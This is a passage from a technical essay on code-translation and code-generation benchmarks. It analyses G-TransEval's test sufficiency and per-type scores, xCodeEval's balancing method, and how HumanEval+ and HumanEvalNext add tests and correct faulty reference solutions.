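A handful of inputs is too few to support Jiao and colleagues' claim that the check ensures all parallel programs have the same functionality. G-TransEval has an average of 5 tests per item, for programs of about 14 lines, according to a count in *TransLibEval*. Some other translation benchmarks have far more, such as AVATAR with 25 and xCodeEval with 47. If a wrong program gives the right output on a share h of inputs, and the test inputs are a random sample, it passes five tests with probability h⁵. This probability is 33% for a program that is right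 on 80% of inputs and 3% for one that is right on half of them. People can choose inputs that catch more errors than random ones, so the real figures may be lower, but Jiao and colleagues report neither coverage nor a mutation score.

There is better evidence on false rejects. Fan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent general-purpose model, on the benchmark three times. From C# to Java, it passed on 1,199 of 1,200 attempts (99.92%), so the tests in that direction rarely, if ever, reject correct programs, at least those written the way this model writes them. By comparison, more than a quarter of the C++-to-Python items in the original TransCoder set had some fault. A high pass rate can't rule out false accepts, because tests that are too easy would also produce it.

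### What independent authors can catch

G-TransEval relies on pairs of people working independently on both the parallel solutions and the tests. Two people should rarely make the same mistake, so comparing their work should expose most errors. Suppose each person gets 5% of the 1,600 translations wrong, or 80 programs. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about 4 programs.

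Engineers once hoped to make safety-critical software reliable on the same principle. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run side by side, and the majority decides the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

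Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

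The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. To work out how often failures should coincide by chance, let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. If failures are independent, the chances that none or exactly one of the programs fails on a given input are

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ · [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

and the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the failure rates that Knight and Leveson observed, this gives about 127 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, roughly ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

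About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, one task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Several students checked whether the angle between the points was zero but forgot that the points are also on a line if the angle is 180 degrees, even though the specification was clear on this. Shared failures occurred both within and between the two universities.

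Independent work still helped a lot. On average, a program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. Based on the published counts of shared failures, two programs picked at random both failed on about 13 in a million. That is more than the 0.4 expected if failures were independent, but comparing a program with a second one would still have exposed about 98% of the first one's failures. This figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because a single bad program caused half of all the failures and few others shared its mistakes.

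Algirdas Avizienis, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had followed no proper development method and that the programs had too little testing. They pointed to their own experiment with six programs, where only one pair of identical faults appeared among the 82 found before acceptance.

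In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can still make programs fail on the same input, and that their critics had never tested for independence. They also cited a NASA-led study with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, which also rejected independence and which one of the critics had worked on. The reply seems convincing to me on independence. Neither side had run a controlled comparison, so it remained unclear whether a stricter method would reduce the overlap.

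Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found the same pattern in AI-written programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, they gave the original specification to coding agents and tested 48 of the resulting programs on a million inputs. More than one program failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Taking the majority vote of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. They trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought ambiguity had played no role in the shared failures they found. Ambiguity should cause less trouble in translation, because the translator can run the original program to see what it does.

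Writing the solutions in several languages protects against errors less than one might expect. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. Taking the majority vote of five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The benefit depended much more on which models were combined than on which languages were. In G-TransEval, the same two people may have written all the new versions of an item, so agreement among five programs cannot be counted as five independent checks.

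The number of shared errors that went undetected is hard to estimate. In the example with 80 wrong translations per author, it would be 4 if the two authors made mistakes independently, and 40 if they had half their mistakes in common. The true overlap is probably well below half, because Knight and Leveson's figure includes faults shared by any two of 27 programs.

*TransLibEval* took an approach that requires less work, with one person translating and another reviewing. But a reviewer who has already seen one solution may accept its assumptions. Having two people write solutions independently takes about twice as much work and seems better at exposing misunderstandings, if they compare their programs carefully.

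Shared assumptions are most dangerous when they also affect the tests. In their reply, Knight and Leveson suggest that people who write test data are likely to make the same mistakes as the programmers. One example function in the G-TransEval paper reads the first letter of a string. If the string is empty, the Java version stops with an error, while the C++ version writes to the wrong place in memory and may carry on. If the person writing the tests also assumes that every string has at least one letter, no test will reveal this difference.

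## G-TransEval: what separate difficulty categories show

In 2023 Jiao and colleagues ran six models on G-TransEval and reported the pass rate for each type separately. Four were small models that specialize in code, including CodeT5 and TransCoder-ST. The other two were large language models, StarCoderBase (an open model with 15.5 billion parameters) and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. All six are now old, but their scores show why separate categories are useful in a benchmark and how easily small differences can mislead.

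### The 2023 results

These are the results from Java to C++ for four of the models, in percent:

| Model | Type 1: token | Type 2: syntax | Type 3: library | Type 4: algorithm | Items solved, of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 90.4 | 72.8 | 48.0 | 0 | 264 |
| TransCoder-ST | 97.6 | 71.2 | 40.8 | 4.0 | 263 |
| StarCoderBase | 96.0 | 93.6 | 78.4 | 48.0 | 347 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 99.2 | 87.2 | 81.6 | 68.0 | 352 |

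CodeT5 and TransCoder-ST solved almost the same number of items, but TransCoder-ST did better on type 1 and CodeT5 on type 3. Only CodeT5 had trained on parallel programs. Jiao and colleagues concluded that training without parallel programs is better for simple translations, but that models learn from parallel programs which library calls correspond between languages.

The G-TransEval paper describes TransCoder-ST's accuracy as 7.9% higher than CodeT5's on type 1, and CodeT5's as 17.6% higher than TransCoder-ST's on type 3. These are relative differences. Both gaps are 7.2 percentage points, or nine items out of 125. The second percentage is larger only because both models score lower on type 3.

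The other directions give mixed support for the conclusion. From C++ to Java, CodeT5 was far ahead of TransCoder-ST on type 3 (58.4% to 36.8%). From Java to Python the pattern reversed, with CodeT5 ahead on type 1 (88.0% to 80.8%) and TransCoder-ST slightly ahead on the other three types.

The types are more informative about the large models. Averaged over the six directions with published scores, the results were:

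| Model | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 85.6 | 69.5 | 51.6 | 1.3 |
| StarCoderBase | 83.5 | 81.1 | 77.6 | 58.7 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 94.9 | 87.7 | 88.5 | 72.7 |

StarCoderBase was no better than CodeT5 on type 1, but it was 26 points better on type 3 and 57 points better on type 4. An overall score would have shown that StarCoderBase was ahead, but not on which types. On type 4, gpt-3.5-turbo scored between 64% and 88% depending on the direction, while 17 of the 20 scores from the four small models were zero.

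Types 2 and 3 were about equally hard for gpt-3.5-turbo, which scored higher on type 3 in four of the six translation directions. So the order of difficulty that Jiao and colleagues had found with small models already didn't fully hold when they published the benchmark. They suggest that large models had seen enough code to learn the common libraries.

An experiment with less training data supports this explanation. When CodeT5 trained on 1,000 pairs of programs instead of 8,389, its accuracy fell by 11.0% on type 2 and 43.3% on type 3. With only 100 pairs, it fell by 70.3% and 91.2%. (These must be relative declines too, because CodeT5's published type-3 scores are all below 91%.) On type 1, 100 pairs were almost as good as the full set. So the types seem to differ in how much a model has to learn from examples, as Jiao and colleagues intended.

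### How the mix decides which model leads

From Java to C++, CodeT5 leads TransCoder-ST by one item on G-TransEval. The TransCoder test set has a different mix. If both models kept their G-TransEval pass rates on each type, their scores with its 384, 341 and 223 items of types 1 to 3 would be

CodeT5: (384 × 90.4 + 341 × 72.8 + 223 × 48.0) / 948 = 74.1%

TransCoder-ST: (384 × 97.6 + 341 × 71.2 + 223 × 40.8) / 948 = 74.7%

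Now TransCoder-ST leads, although neither model has changed. CodeT5 trails TransCoder-ST by 7.2 points on type 1, but leads by 1.6 on type 2 and by 7.2 on type 3. When there are as many type 1 items as type 3 items, the two large gaps cancel, and CodeT5's small lead on type 2 outweighs the one item it loses by on type 4. The TransCoder test set has many more type 1 items than type 3 items, which favors TransCoder-ST.

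Both leads are so small that a different selection of items could easily have reversed them, so neither mix shows which model is better.

### Standard errors

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the makers had drawn other items of the same kind. For one category with n items and a pass rate p,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true rate is usually within two standard errors of the observed one. gpt-3.5-turbo scored 68% on the 25 type 4 items, so the standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 25) = 0.093, or about 9 points. With 125 items, it would be about 4 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

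The standard error formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. It gives CodeT5's score of 0 on type 4 a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. But a model with a true pass rate of 11% would still fail all 25 items about 5% of the time, so a score of 0 is compatible with true rates up to roughly 11%. TransCoder-ST's 4% is a single solved item, which doesn't show that it was any better than CodeT5.

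gpt-3.5-turbo scored 16 points lower on type 4 than on type 3, averaged over six translation directions, but the six type 4 scores come from the same 25 items. The standard error of the gap is about 9 points if an item that is hard in one direction is hard in all of them, because the other five directions then add almost no information. It is about 4 points if an item's difficulty in one direction is unrelated to its difficulty in the others. Type 4 was probably harder, but 25 items are too few to estimate the difference precisely.

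For a weighted total, the errors of the categories combine as

standard error = √(w₁² p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + w₂² p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + …)

where w is each category's weight. On G-TransEval's own mix, this gives 2.0 points for CodeT5 and 1.9 for TransCoder-ST. If the two models had solved separate sets of items, the standard error of the difference between them would be √(2.0² + 1.9²), or 2.8 points. With the TransCoder mix it is also 2.8. The leads are only 0.25 and 0.6 points.

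All these figures are calculated as if the items were a random sample from a larger pool, but Jiao and colleagues chose them by hand. The standard error therefore reflects only random sampling variation, not bias in their selection or errors in the tests and type labels.

### Comparing models on the same items

In reality both models translated the same items, which allows a more precise comparison. Items that both solve, or both fail, say nothing about which model is better. Let b be the number of items that only the first model solves and c the number that only the second solves. The difference in their scores is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

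√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The published pass rates aren't enough to calculate b and c, but they give a minimum for the total of the two. From Java to C++, the results of CodeT5 and TransCoder-ST must have differed on at least 9 items of type 1, 2 of type 2, 9 of type 3 and 1 of type 4, or 21 in total. Even at that minimum, the standard error of the difference would be 1.1 points on G-TransEval's mix and 1.2 on the other. The leads of 0.25 and 0.6 points are therefore well within sampling error, and if the results differed on more items, the leads would be less certain.

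Adding items would make comparisons between models more precise, but only slowly. If two models' results differ on 15% of items, a benchmark needs about 6,000 items before a one-point lead equals two standard errors.

The same method gives a clearer result for type 1, where TransCoder-ST solved 122 items and CodeT5 solved 113. If the models were equally good, each item that only one of them solved would be like a coin toss. TransCoder-ST failed only three items, so the split must be between 9 to 0 and 12 to 3 in its favor. The chance of a result at least that lopsided, in favor of either model, is between 0.4% and 3.5%. This lead is therefore unlikely to be luck, but comparing two models on four types in several translation directions will produce a few such results by chance.

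CodeT5's nine-item lead on type 3 is weaker evidence, because both models failed many of these items. The lead would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the models disagreed on 17 or fewer of the 125 items, and two models with such different training probably disagreed on more.

Few translation papers publish the item-by-item results that such a comparison needs. Yang and colleagues, who repaired the TransCoder test set, did use a paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, to compare their system UniTrans with the models it builds on. They describe applying it across six translation datasets, one for each direction. If they entered only one pair of scores per direction, the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 3%, which occurs when all six differences favor the same system. Such a test can show that an improvement is consistent, but it doesn't account for how many items each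 score is based on.

### How many items each category should get

The number of items in a category determines how precise its score is. In a plain average over all items, that number also determines how much the category counts in the total. Type 4 counts for one sixteenth of a G-TransEval score only because the researchers included 25 such items. They could have included any number of items of each type and applied weights afterwards.

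Equal quotas are usually best for comparing the types with each other. With 100 items of each type instead of 125, 125, 125 and 25, the standard error for type 4 would have been half as large, and the errors for the other types only 12% larger. Type-4 code was probably too scarce for equal quotas.

Real-world proportions make sense when the total score is meant to predict performance on a particular job. A company that wants to move its Java code to C++ could sort a random sample of its functions by type and build a test set with the same mix. A general benchmark that copied the proportions of an existing collection, such as GeeksforGeeks, would only look realistic.

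The third option is to add items where the results are most uncertain. For a fixed number of items, the weighted total has the smallest error when each category's share is proportional to w√(p(1 − p)). Categories with pass rates near 50% get more items and those near 0% or 100% get fewer. Here is how three ways of dividing 375 items would work for CodeT5, using its Java-to-C++ pass rates and the weights of the TransCoder test set:

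| Allocation | Items of types 1, 2 and 3 | Standard error, total | Standard error, type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 125, 125, 125 | 2.07 points | 4.5 points |
| Same as the weights | 152, 135, 88 | 2.10 points | 5.3 points |
| Smallest error for the total | 113, 151, 111 | 2.05 points | 4.7 points |

The choice hardly affects the total but has more effect on the separate categories, which is a good argument for equal quotas as a default.

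Targeted additions are more useful for comparing two strong models, because only items on which they disagree help separate them. If both pass 99% of type-1 items, adding another hundred would help very little. But the benchmark's makers have to guess which categories will be uncertain, and the guess goes out of date as models improve. For example, an allocation based on CodeT5's scores would have been poor for gpt-3.5-turbo.

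### Balancing several attributes at once

G-TransEval balances only one attribute, the type, which the researchers could do by hand. For *xCodeEval*, Khan, Bari and colleagues (2023) had to balance a much larger collection. They started with 25 million programs submitted for 7,514 problems on Codeforces, a programming contest site. Each problem has one or more tags for the techniques that solve it, such as "greedy" or "binary search". The largest groups would dominate a random sample. For example, the programs available for training translation models include 3.7 million in C++ and only 6,334 in PHP.

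They set aside 1,354 problems for evaluation and divided the submissions for them into a small validation set, for use during development, and a larger test set. To choose the split, they generated many random ones and discarded any in which a tag appeared in only one of the two sets. For each remaining split, they calculated the ratio of validation to test submissions for every tag and took the geometric mean of these ratios. They kept the split whose mean was closest to the intended ratio.

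A geometric mean suits ratios because it treats doubling and halving as equal and opposite. If the target is 0.2 and two tags have ratios of 0.4 and 0.1, the geometric mean is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2, while the ordinary mean is 0.25. But this is also a weakness, because the lopsided split gets the same perfect score as one with both ratios at exactly 0.2. Adding up each tag's distance from the target would have avoided this.

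The sets were still far too large to run, with about 647,000 C++ submissions in the test set for one task. Khan and colleagues chose among them using a method for analyzing flows in networks, such as water in pipes. Each selected submission is one unit of flow, which runs from a source to its problem, then to one of the problem's tags, and then to a sink. The flow through each problem and each tag has a minimum and a maximum. A standard algorithm then finds a flow that respects all the limits, if one exists.

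For example, suppose problem A has the tag "math" and 50 submissions, problem B has the tags "math" and "greedy" and 4 submissions, and problem C has the tag "greedy" and 2 submissions. We want one to three submissions per problem and three per tag. One solution is to take three from A for "math", and one from B and two from C for "greedy". Six submissions drawn at random would on average include more than five from A.

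The limits are chosen by a search that ranks candidates first by how close their total is to the target, which for translation was 2,000 test programs per source language. Ties are broken by the highest minimum per tag, then the lowest maximum per tag, and finally the limits per problem. The final translation test set has between 1,651 and 2,026 programs in each of 11 languages, without the large surplus of C++ programs.

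The network counts each submission towards only one tag, even if its problem has several. In the example, the submission from B also has the tag "math", so the selection actually contains four "math" programs. The method therefore guarantees the minimum number of programs for each tag but not the maximum. The network also doesn't account for difficulty, so two tags with equal numbers of programs may still differ greatly in how hard their problems are.

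Prioritizing tags over problems also makes the scores less precise. Submissions for the same problem tend to be similarly easy or hard, so ten programs for one problem provide less information than one program for each of ten problems. For a benchmark that mainly reports an overall score, it would be better to spread the selection over as many problems as possible.

The method is worth using when there are millions of labeled candidates. It would not have helped G-TransEval, because type-4 items had to be collected before any algorithm could balance them.

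### Scores in 2026

Fan and colleagues ran newer models on all 400 items in all 20 translation directions. They averaged three runs and reported scores by language pair, but not by type. On average, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 92.9%, GPT-3.5-turbo 93.2% and GPT-4o-mini 87.0%. UniTrans, which runs on GPT-3.5-turbo and uses test feedback to repair its translations, had the highest average at 94.4%.

No scores by type seem to have been published since 2023, but a model's total score limits how low its score on each type can be. From C++ to Java, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 99.75% of 1,200 attempts, so it failed three. Type 4 accounts for 75 of the attempts, so the model passed at least 96% of them even if all three failures were of that type. From Java to Python it failed five, so its type-4 score was at least 93%. In 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 68% and 72% on type 4 in these two directions. Scores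 on all four types in these directions are now close to 100%, so they can't separate strong models.

Scores in other directions can still rise a lot, but algorithms (type 4) are not the main reason. From Python to C++, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed only 76.3% of attempts, with 284 failures. Even if it failed every type 4 attempt, it also failed at least 209 of the 1,125 attempts on types 1 to 3, or 19%. From C++ to Python, it failed at most 0.8% of attempts on those types. The items are the same, so direction matters far more here than type. CodeT5 showed a similar asymmetry in 2023, scoring 68.0% on type 3 from Java to Python and 44.8% in reverse.

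Fan and colleagues attribute this to the information each language contains. A C++ function declares the type of every parameter, while a Python or JavaScript function usually doesn't, so the model has to infer the types. Across the methods they studied, a wrong function signature (the names and types of what a function takes and returns) caused about 35% of the failures they sampled on G-TransEval, compared with 20% on the repaired TransCoder set. Logical errors caused about 22%. Lists and other library types make up 40% of the types in G-TransEval's signatures but 7% in the TransCoder set.

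Some of these failures look like false rejects. In one example, a JavaScript function joins two large numbers stored as lists of digits. The C# reference uses `List<int>`, but the model's translation used `int[]`, which was incompatible with the tests. Both are reasonable ways to represent a JavaScript array. The 2023 prompt for gpt-3.5-turbo contained only the source function and an instruction to translate it, so it didn't specify which type the tests expected. Adding the target signature to the prompt would remove this problem, as it did for GPT-3.5 on the TransCoder set, and would show how much of the gap between directions reflects real translation errors.

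G-TransEval can still separate some models. GPT-4o-mini is about six points behind the other two general-purpose models, which is nearly three standard errors even if we count only the 400 items and ignore the extra translation directions. It falls behind mostly when translating from Python and JavaScript. From Python to C#, GPT-4o-mini passed 64.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 86.9%, but from C# to Java both passed more than 98%. The 0.4-point gap between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the much older GPT-3.5-turbo is no evidence of a difference. The study did not include the strongest models of 2026.

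Scores from different studies are hard to compare even for the same model. In the six directions that Jiao and colleagues published, gpt-3.5-turbo solved 89.3% of the tasks, while Fan and colleagues' results for the same directions average about 95%. Fan and colleagues used a version from November 2023, and the prompts and the method of extracting code from the model's answers may also have differed. Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on other datasets in *CodeTransBenchmark* and found that extraction alone can have a large effect. The measured accuracy of Codestral, a code model from Mistral, rose from 23.7% to 56.3% when they replaced a script that only removed formatting marks with one that also recognized explanations around the code.

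G-TransEval's type 3 mostly covers common standard libraries. It would need less familiar ones, such as the third-party libraries in *TransLibEval*, to distinguish between models today.

Contamination may also have raised the 2026 scores. To check, Fan and colleagues collected 50 C++ programs for problems that appeared online after the three general-purpose models' training data ended, and had each model translate the programs to Python and Java. All six scores were 2.2 to 9.2 points lower than on G-TransEval. They consider the effect limited because the new problems also differ in length and difficulty. With 50 programs, each score has a standard error of about 3 or 4 points, so most of the individual gaps could be chance. The drop in all six scores suggests some effect, but the scores share the same 50 programs, and harder problems would also lower all of them.

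## HumanEval+: adding tests to an existing benchmark

Some of the programs in G-TransEval came from HumanEval, the 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues published in 2021 along with their formula for pass@k. HumanEval became the usual benchmark for code generation, although it had only a handful of tests per problem. In 2023 another team wrote about 80 times as many tests for the same problems and called the result HumanEval+. They ran the same programs on both sets of tests, so the difference in scores comes only from the tests.

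### What HumanEval contains

Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex, the model they wanted to test, had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, which included solutions to many existing problems. For example, more than ten public repositories contained solutions to Codeforces problems.

Each prompt gives a function's first line and a short description, often with examples. In one item, the function must return the sum of the odd numbers in even positions in a list. In an example, the answer for [5, 8, 7, 1] is 12, which shows that positions are numbered from zero (5 is at position 0 and 7 is at position 2). If they were numbered from one, the answer would be 1.

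Some of the problems resemble simple programming interview questions, and they have no difficulty labels. In 2021 the largest version of Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each, while GPT-3 solved none.

Chen and colleagues report an average of 7.7 tests per item. Other counts are a little higher, partly because four items compare the program with the reference on about 100 random inputs. At least one item has only one test.

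### A wrong program that passed

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, begin with an item that asks for the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common. ChatGPT's program, slightly simplified, was:

```
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The program sorts the shared elements, but the last line turns them into a set again, and Python doesn't guarantee the order of a set. In the standard version of Python, a small set has eight slots, and a small whole number normally goes into the slot given by its remainder after division by eight. Python reads the slots in order, so 2, 3 and 4 come out sorted, but 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out first.

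HumanEval's inputs include [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], for which the program correctly returns [2, 3]. The number 8 occurs in several inputs but never in both lists, so the program passes every test. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], it returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

### How EvalPlus generates tests

Liu and colleagues call their method EvalPlus. For each item, they showed ChatGPT the reference solution and some of the existing inputs, and asked for new inputs that would be hard to handle. Three such prompts produced about 30 inputs, called seeds. A language model is useful here because some functions need inputs with a special structure, such as palindromes, which a random generator would rarely produce. But ChatGPT was too slow and expensive to write all the inputs.

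The next step, type-aware mutation, makes small changes to the seeds based on their data type. A whole number goes up or down by 1, a string loses or repeats a part, and a list loses, repeats or gains an element. List elements also change by the rules for their own type. Each valid new input joins the pool, so later steps can change it further.

EvalPlus also reuses fragments of earlier inputs, and one such step could expose the mistake in `common`. Given the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], copying the 8 into the second list makes it [3, 2, 8], and the program then returns [8, 2, 3]. Liu and colleagues aimed for 1,000 mutated inputs per item, with a limit of one hour.

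Some mutated inputs are invalid. For example, if a function is only meant for positive numbers, a mutation may change 1 to 0, and a correct program could fail. To prevent this, EvalPlus discards inputs that violate a contract, which is a condition that every input must meet, such as `assert n > 0`. Liu and colleagues wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 items.

Finally, EvalPlus runs the model's program and the reference solution on each input and compares their outputs. The outputs have to match exactly, except that decimal numbers may differ slightly. Each test has a time limit of 0.2 seconds or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever is longer.

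HumanEval+ has an average of 764.1 tests per item, compared with 9.6 for HumanEval when counted the same way. The minimum per item rose from 1 to 12.

### Scores before and after

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models. The table shows results for seven of them, each giving one answer per item without random sampling. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the share of programs failing HumanEval+ that had passed the original tests.

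| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Items lost | Wrong programs that the old tests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 | 51% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 | 24% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 | 27% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 | 13% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 15 | 16% |
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 29.3% | 8 | 7% |
| InCoder-6.7B | 15.9% | 12.2% | 6 | 4% |

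GPT-4 passed the old tests on 145 items and the new ones on 125. If the new tests are right, it wrote 39 wrong programs and the old tests accepted 20 of them, a false-accept rate of 51%. The rate for StarCoder was only 7%, probably because weak models often write programs that fail on almost any input, while a strong model's mistakes more often involve special cases.

The largest relative falls in pass rate that Liu and colleagues report are 23.1% for a single answer generated without randomness and 28.9% for pass@100. The 23.1% fall was for InCoder-6.7B, which went from 26 solved items to 20, a fall of 3.7 percentage points. For some models, the fall was larger with repeated sampling. CodeGen-16B lost 5.0 percentage points at pass@1 and 10.1 at pass@100.

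The new tests also changed some rankings. On HumanEval, ChatGPT solved as many items as WizardCoder-CodeLlama and three more than Phind-CodeLlama. On HumanEval+, it solved two fewer than WizardCoder-CodeLlama and six fewer than Phind-CodeLlama. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two open models are better than ChatGPT.

The conclusion that HumanEval put models in the wrong order is doubtful, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that HumanEval accepted many wrong programs. A lead of six items is significant at the 5% level only if ChatGPT solved none of the items that Phind-CodeLlama failed, which is unlikely. The reversals also disappear when the models sample their programs at random. Phind-CodeLlama is then ahead of ChatGPT on the old tests as well (71.6% to 69.4%), and ChatGPT stays ahead of WizardCoder-CodeLlama on the new ones (62.5% to 54.5%).

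### Faulty reference solutions

The reference solutions are the standard for correctness, so Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all 164. They compared the new versions with the originals and found that 18 of the originals (11%) were faulty. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

One of the ten was meant to check whether a date is valid. It contained these lines:

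```
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so this reference code rejects every date with a day above 30, including valid ones such as 31 December 1999. Brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` would fix it.

None of the original tests exposed this fault, so it probably didn't affect HumanEval scores. But if Liu and colleagues had used the old reference to compute the expected outputs for new inputs, correct programs would have failed on dates like this one.

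The rewritten reference solutions and contracts had faults too. The EvalPlus release notes list further corrections to HumanEval+ in four later versions, three of which include item 32. The same team extended MBPP, a collection of simple Python problems, into a similar benchmark, MBPP+. In April 2024 they removed 21 broken items from its 399 and expected scores to rise by about 4 points. So when scores fall after tests are added, part of the drop can come from tests that reject correct solutions.

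### Shrinking the test suite

Running hundreds of tests on every program takes time, so Liu and colleagues also made a smaller version of the test suite. They aimed to keep as few tests as possible while still catching every mistake the full suite catches, which is known as the set cover problem. Finding the smallest selection can take a very long time, but a greedy method usually gets close. It repeatedly picks the test that catches the most mistakes not yet caught.

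Here is an example with five tests of the function `larger`, which returns the larger of two numbers, and five wrong versions of it:

| Test | Returns the smaller | Always returns `a` | Always returns `b` | Compares squares | Never returns less than 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `larger(3, 3)` | | | | | |
| `larger(5, 2)` | caught | | caught | | |
| `larger(2, 5)` | caught | caught | | | |
| `larger(-5, 2)` | caught | caught | | caught | |
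| `larger(-2, -5)` | caught | | caught | caught | caught |

The greedy method first picks `larger(-2, -5)`, which catches four of the five versions. Either `larger(2, 5)` or `larger(-5, 2)` catches the remaining version, which always returns `a`, so two tests catch all the versions that the five tests catch.

But the smaller suite can miss mistakes that aren't on the list. For example, the wrong version `return b if b > 0 else a` passes `larger(-2, -5)` and both candidates for the second test. It fails `larger(5, 2)`, but the greedy method dropped that test.

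Liu and colleagues also made a reduced version of HumanEval+. The tests they selected had to reach the same branches of the reference solution as the full suite, catch the same mutants (copies of the reference with one planted fault) and catch the same wrong programs from other models. The reduced suite averages 16.1 tests per item, 47 times fewer than the full one. That average includes the original HumanEval tests, so the reduced suite adds only six or seven per item.

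To check how well this works on a new model, they left out each model's own programs when selecting the tests for it. The full suite had caught 20 of GPT-4's programs that the original tests accepted. This is how many of them each selection caught:

| Tests selected to preserve | Average tests per item | GPT-4 programs caught, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | 11.3 | 4 |
| Mutants caught | 11.4 | 9 |
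| Other models' wrong programs caught | 13.8 | 16 |
| All three | 16.1 | 17 |

Real mistakes by other models were by far the best guide to which tests to keep, and branch coverage was a poor one. Later benchmarks have used large collections of submitted programs in a similar way. The reduced suite worked better for weaker models, catching all eight of StarCoder's extra failures but missing three of GPT-4's 20 and three of ChatGPT's 16.

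### What more tests can't fix

HumanEval+ has one reference solution per item. If the prompt leaves something open, whatever the reference does becomes the only accepted answer. For example, if a prompt asks for the most common word in a text and two words tie, the reference might return the first of them, and a program that returns the other would fail. Contracts don't help much because the input is valid. They could exclude ties, but then the tests would no longer cover that case.

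Adding tests makes false rejects more likely, because a program must pass every test. Suppose each test has a 0.01% chance of rejecting a correct program, independently of the others. Ten tests would reject the program 0.1% of the time, and 764 tests about 7% of the time. Real tests are not independent, since an unclear prompt tends to affect many of them or none, so the increase is probably smaller.

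Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem of vague descriptions and suggest adding the contracts to the prompts. This would specify which inputs the program should expect, but not always what it should do with them. The time limit can also be a hidden requirement, because a correct but slow program can fail even if the prompt doesn't mention speed.

### HumanEvalNext

Some of HumanEval's prompts are wrong. One gives 15 as the median of [-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20], but the correct answer is 8. *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering* (Koohestani, de Bekker et al., 2025) reports that ChatGPT also answered 15 when asked about this item, which suggests that it had memorized the benchmark.

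Koohestani and colleagues (*IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, February 2026) revised all 164 items by hand. They corrected prompts and reference solutions and added the types of all parameters, which only the first 30 items had before. They also rewrote most tests as simple comparisons of outputs so that a conversion tool can translate more of the items into other programming languages.

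HumanEvalNext also makes the problems harder, partly by changing them and partly by adding special cases such as negative numbers and empty inputs. It removes some of the examples from prompts that had many. It averages 16 tests per problem, twice as many as HumanEval by the paper's count but far fewer than HumanEval+. The number of problems with fewer than five tests fell from 34 to 2.

The first version took more than 100 hours. A reviewer who had not worked on it then spent only 16 hours checking the changes and found gaps in the tests for 9% of the items, which were given extra tests. The review also led to a redesign of 1% of the items and small wording changes to 15%. As a result, one of the ten models tested lost 5 points, while the others changed by 2 points or less.

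All ten models scored lower on HumanEvalNext than on HumanEval+. These are five of them, with the average for all ten:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | HumanEvalNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-coder | 80.2% | 71.3% | 58.5% |
| Nxcode-CQ | 87.2% | 83.5% | 51.2% |
| starcoder2 | 77.4% | 60.0% | 43.3% |
| CodeQwen1.5 | 87.2% | 45.7% | 11.0% |
| stable-code | 30.7% | 25.6% | 1.8% |
| Average of ten | 70.0% | 58.7% | 38.8% |

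CodeQwen1.5 scored 41.5 points lower on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval, although both contain the same problems. Koohestani and colleagues suspect that it did well on HumanEval partly because of leaked data. That doesn't explain the drop, because a model that had memorized correct solutions would pass most of the new tests too. The two scores seem more likely to come from different set-ups or different versions of the model.

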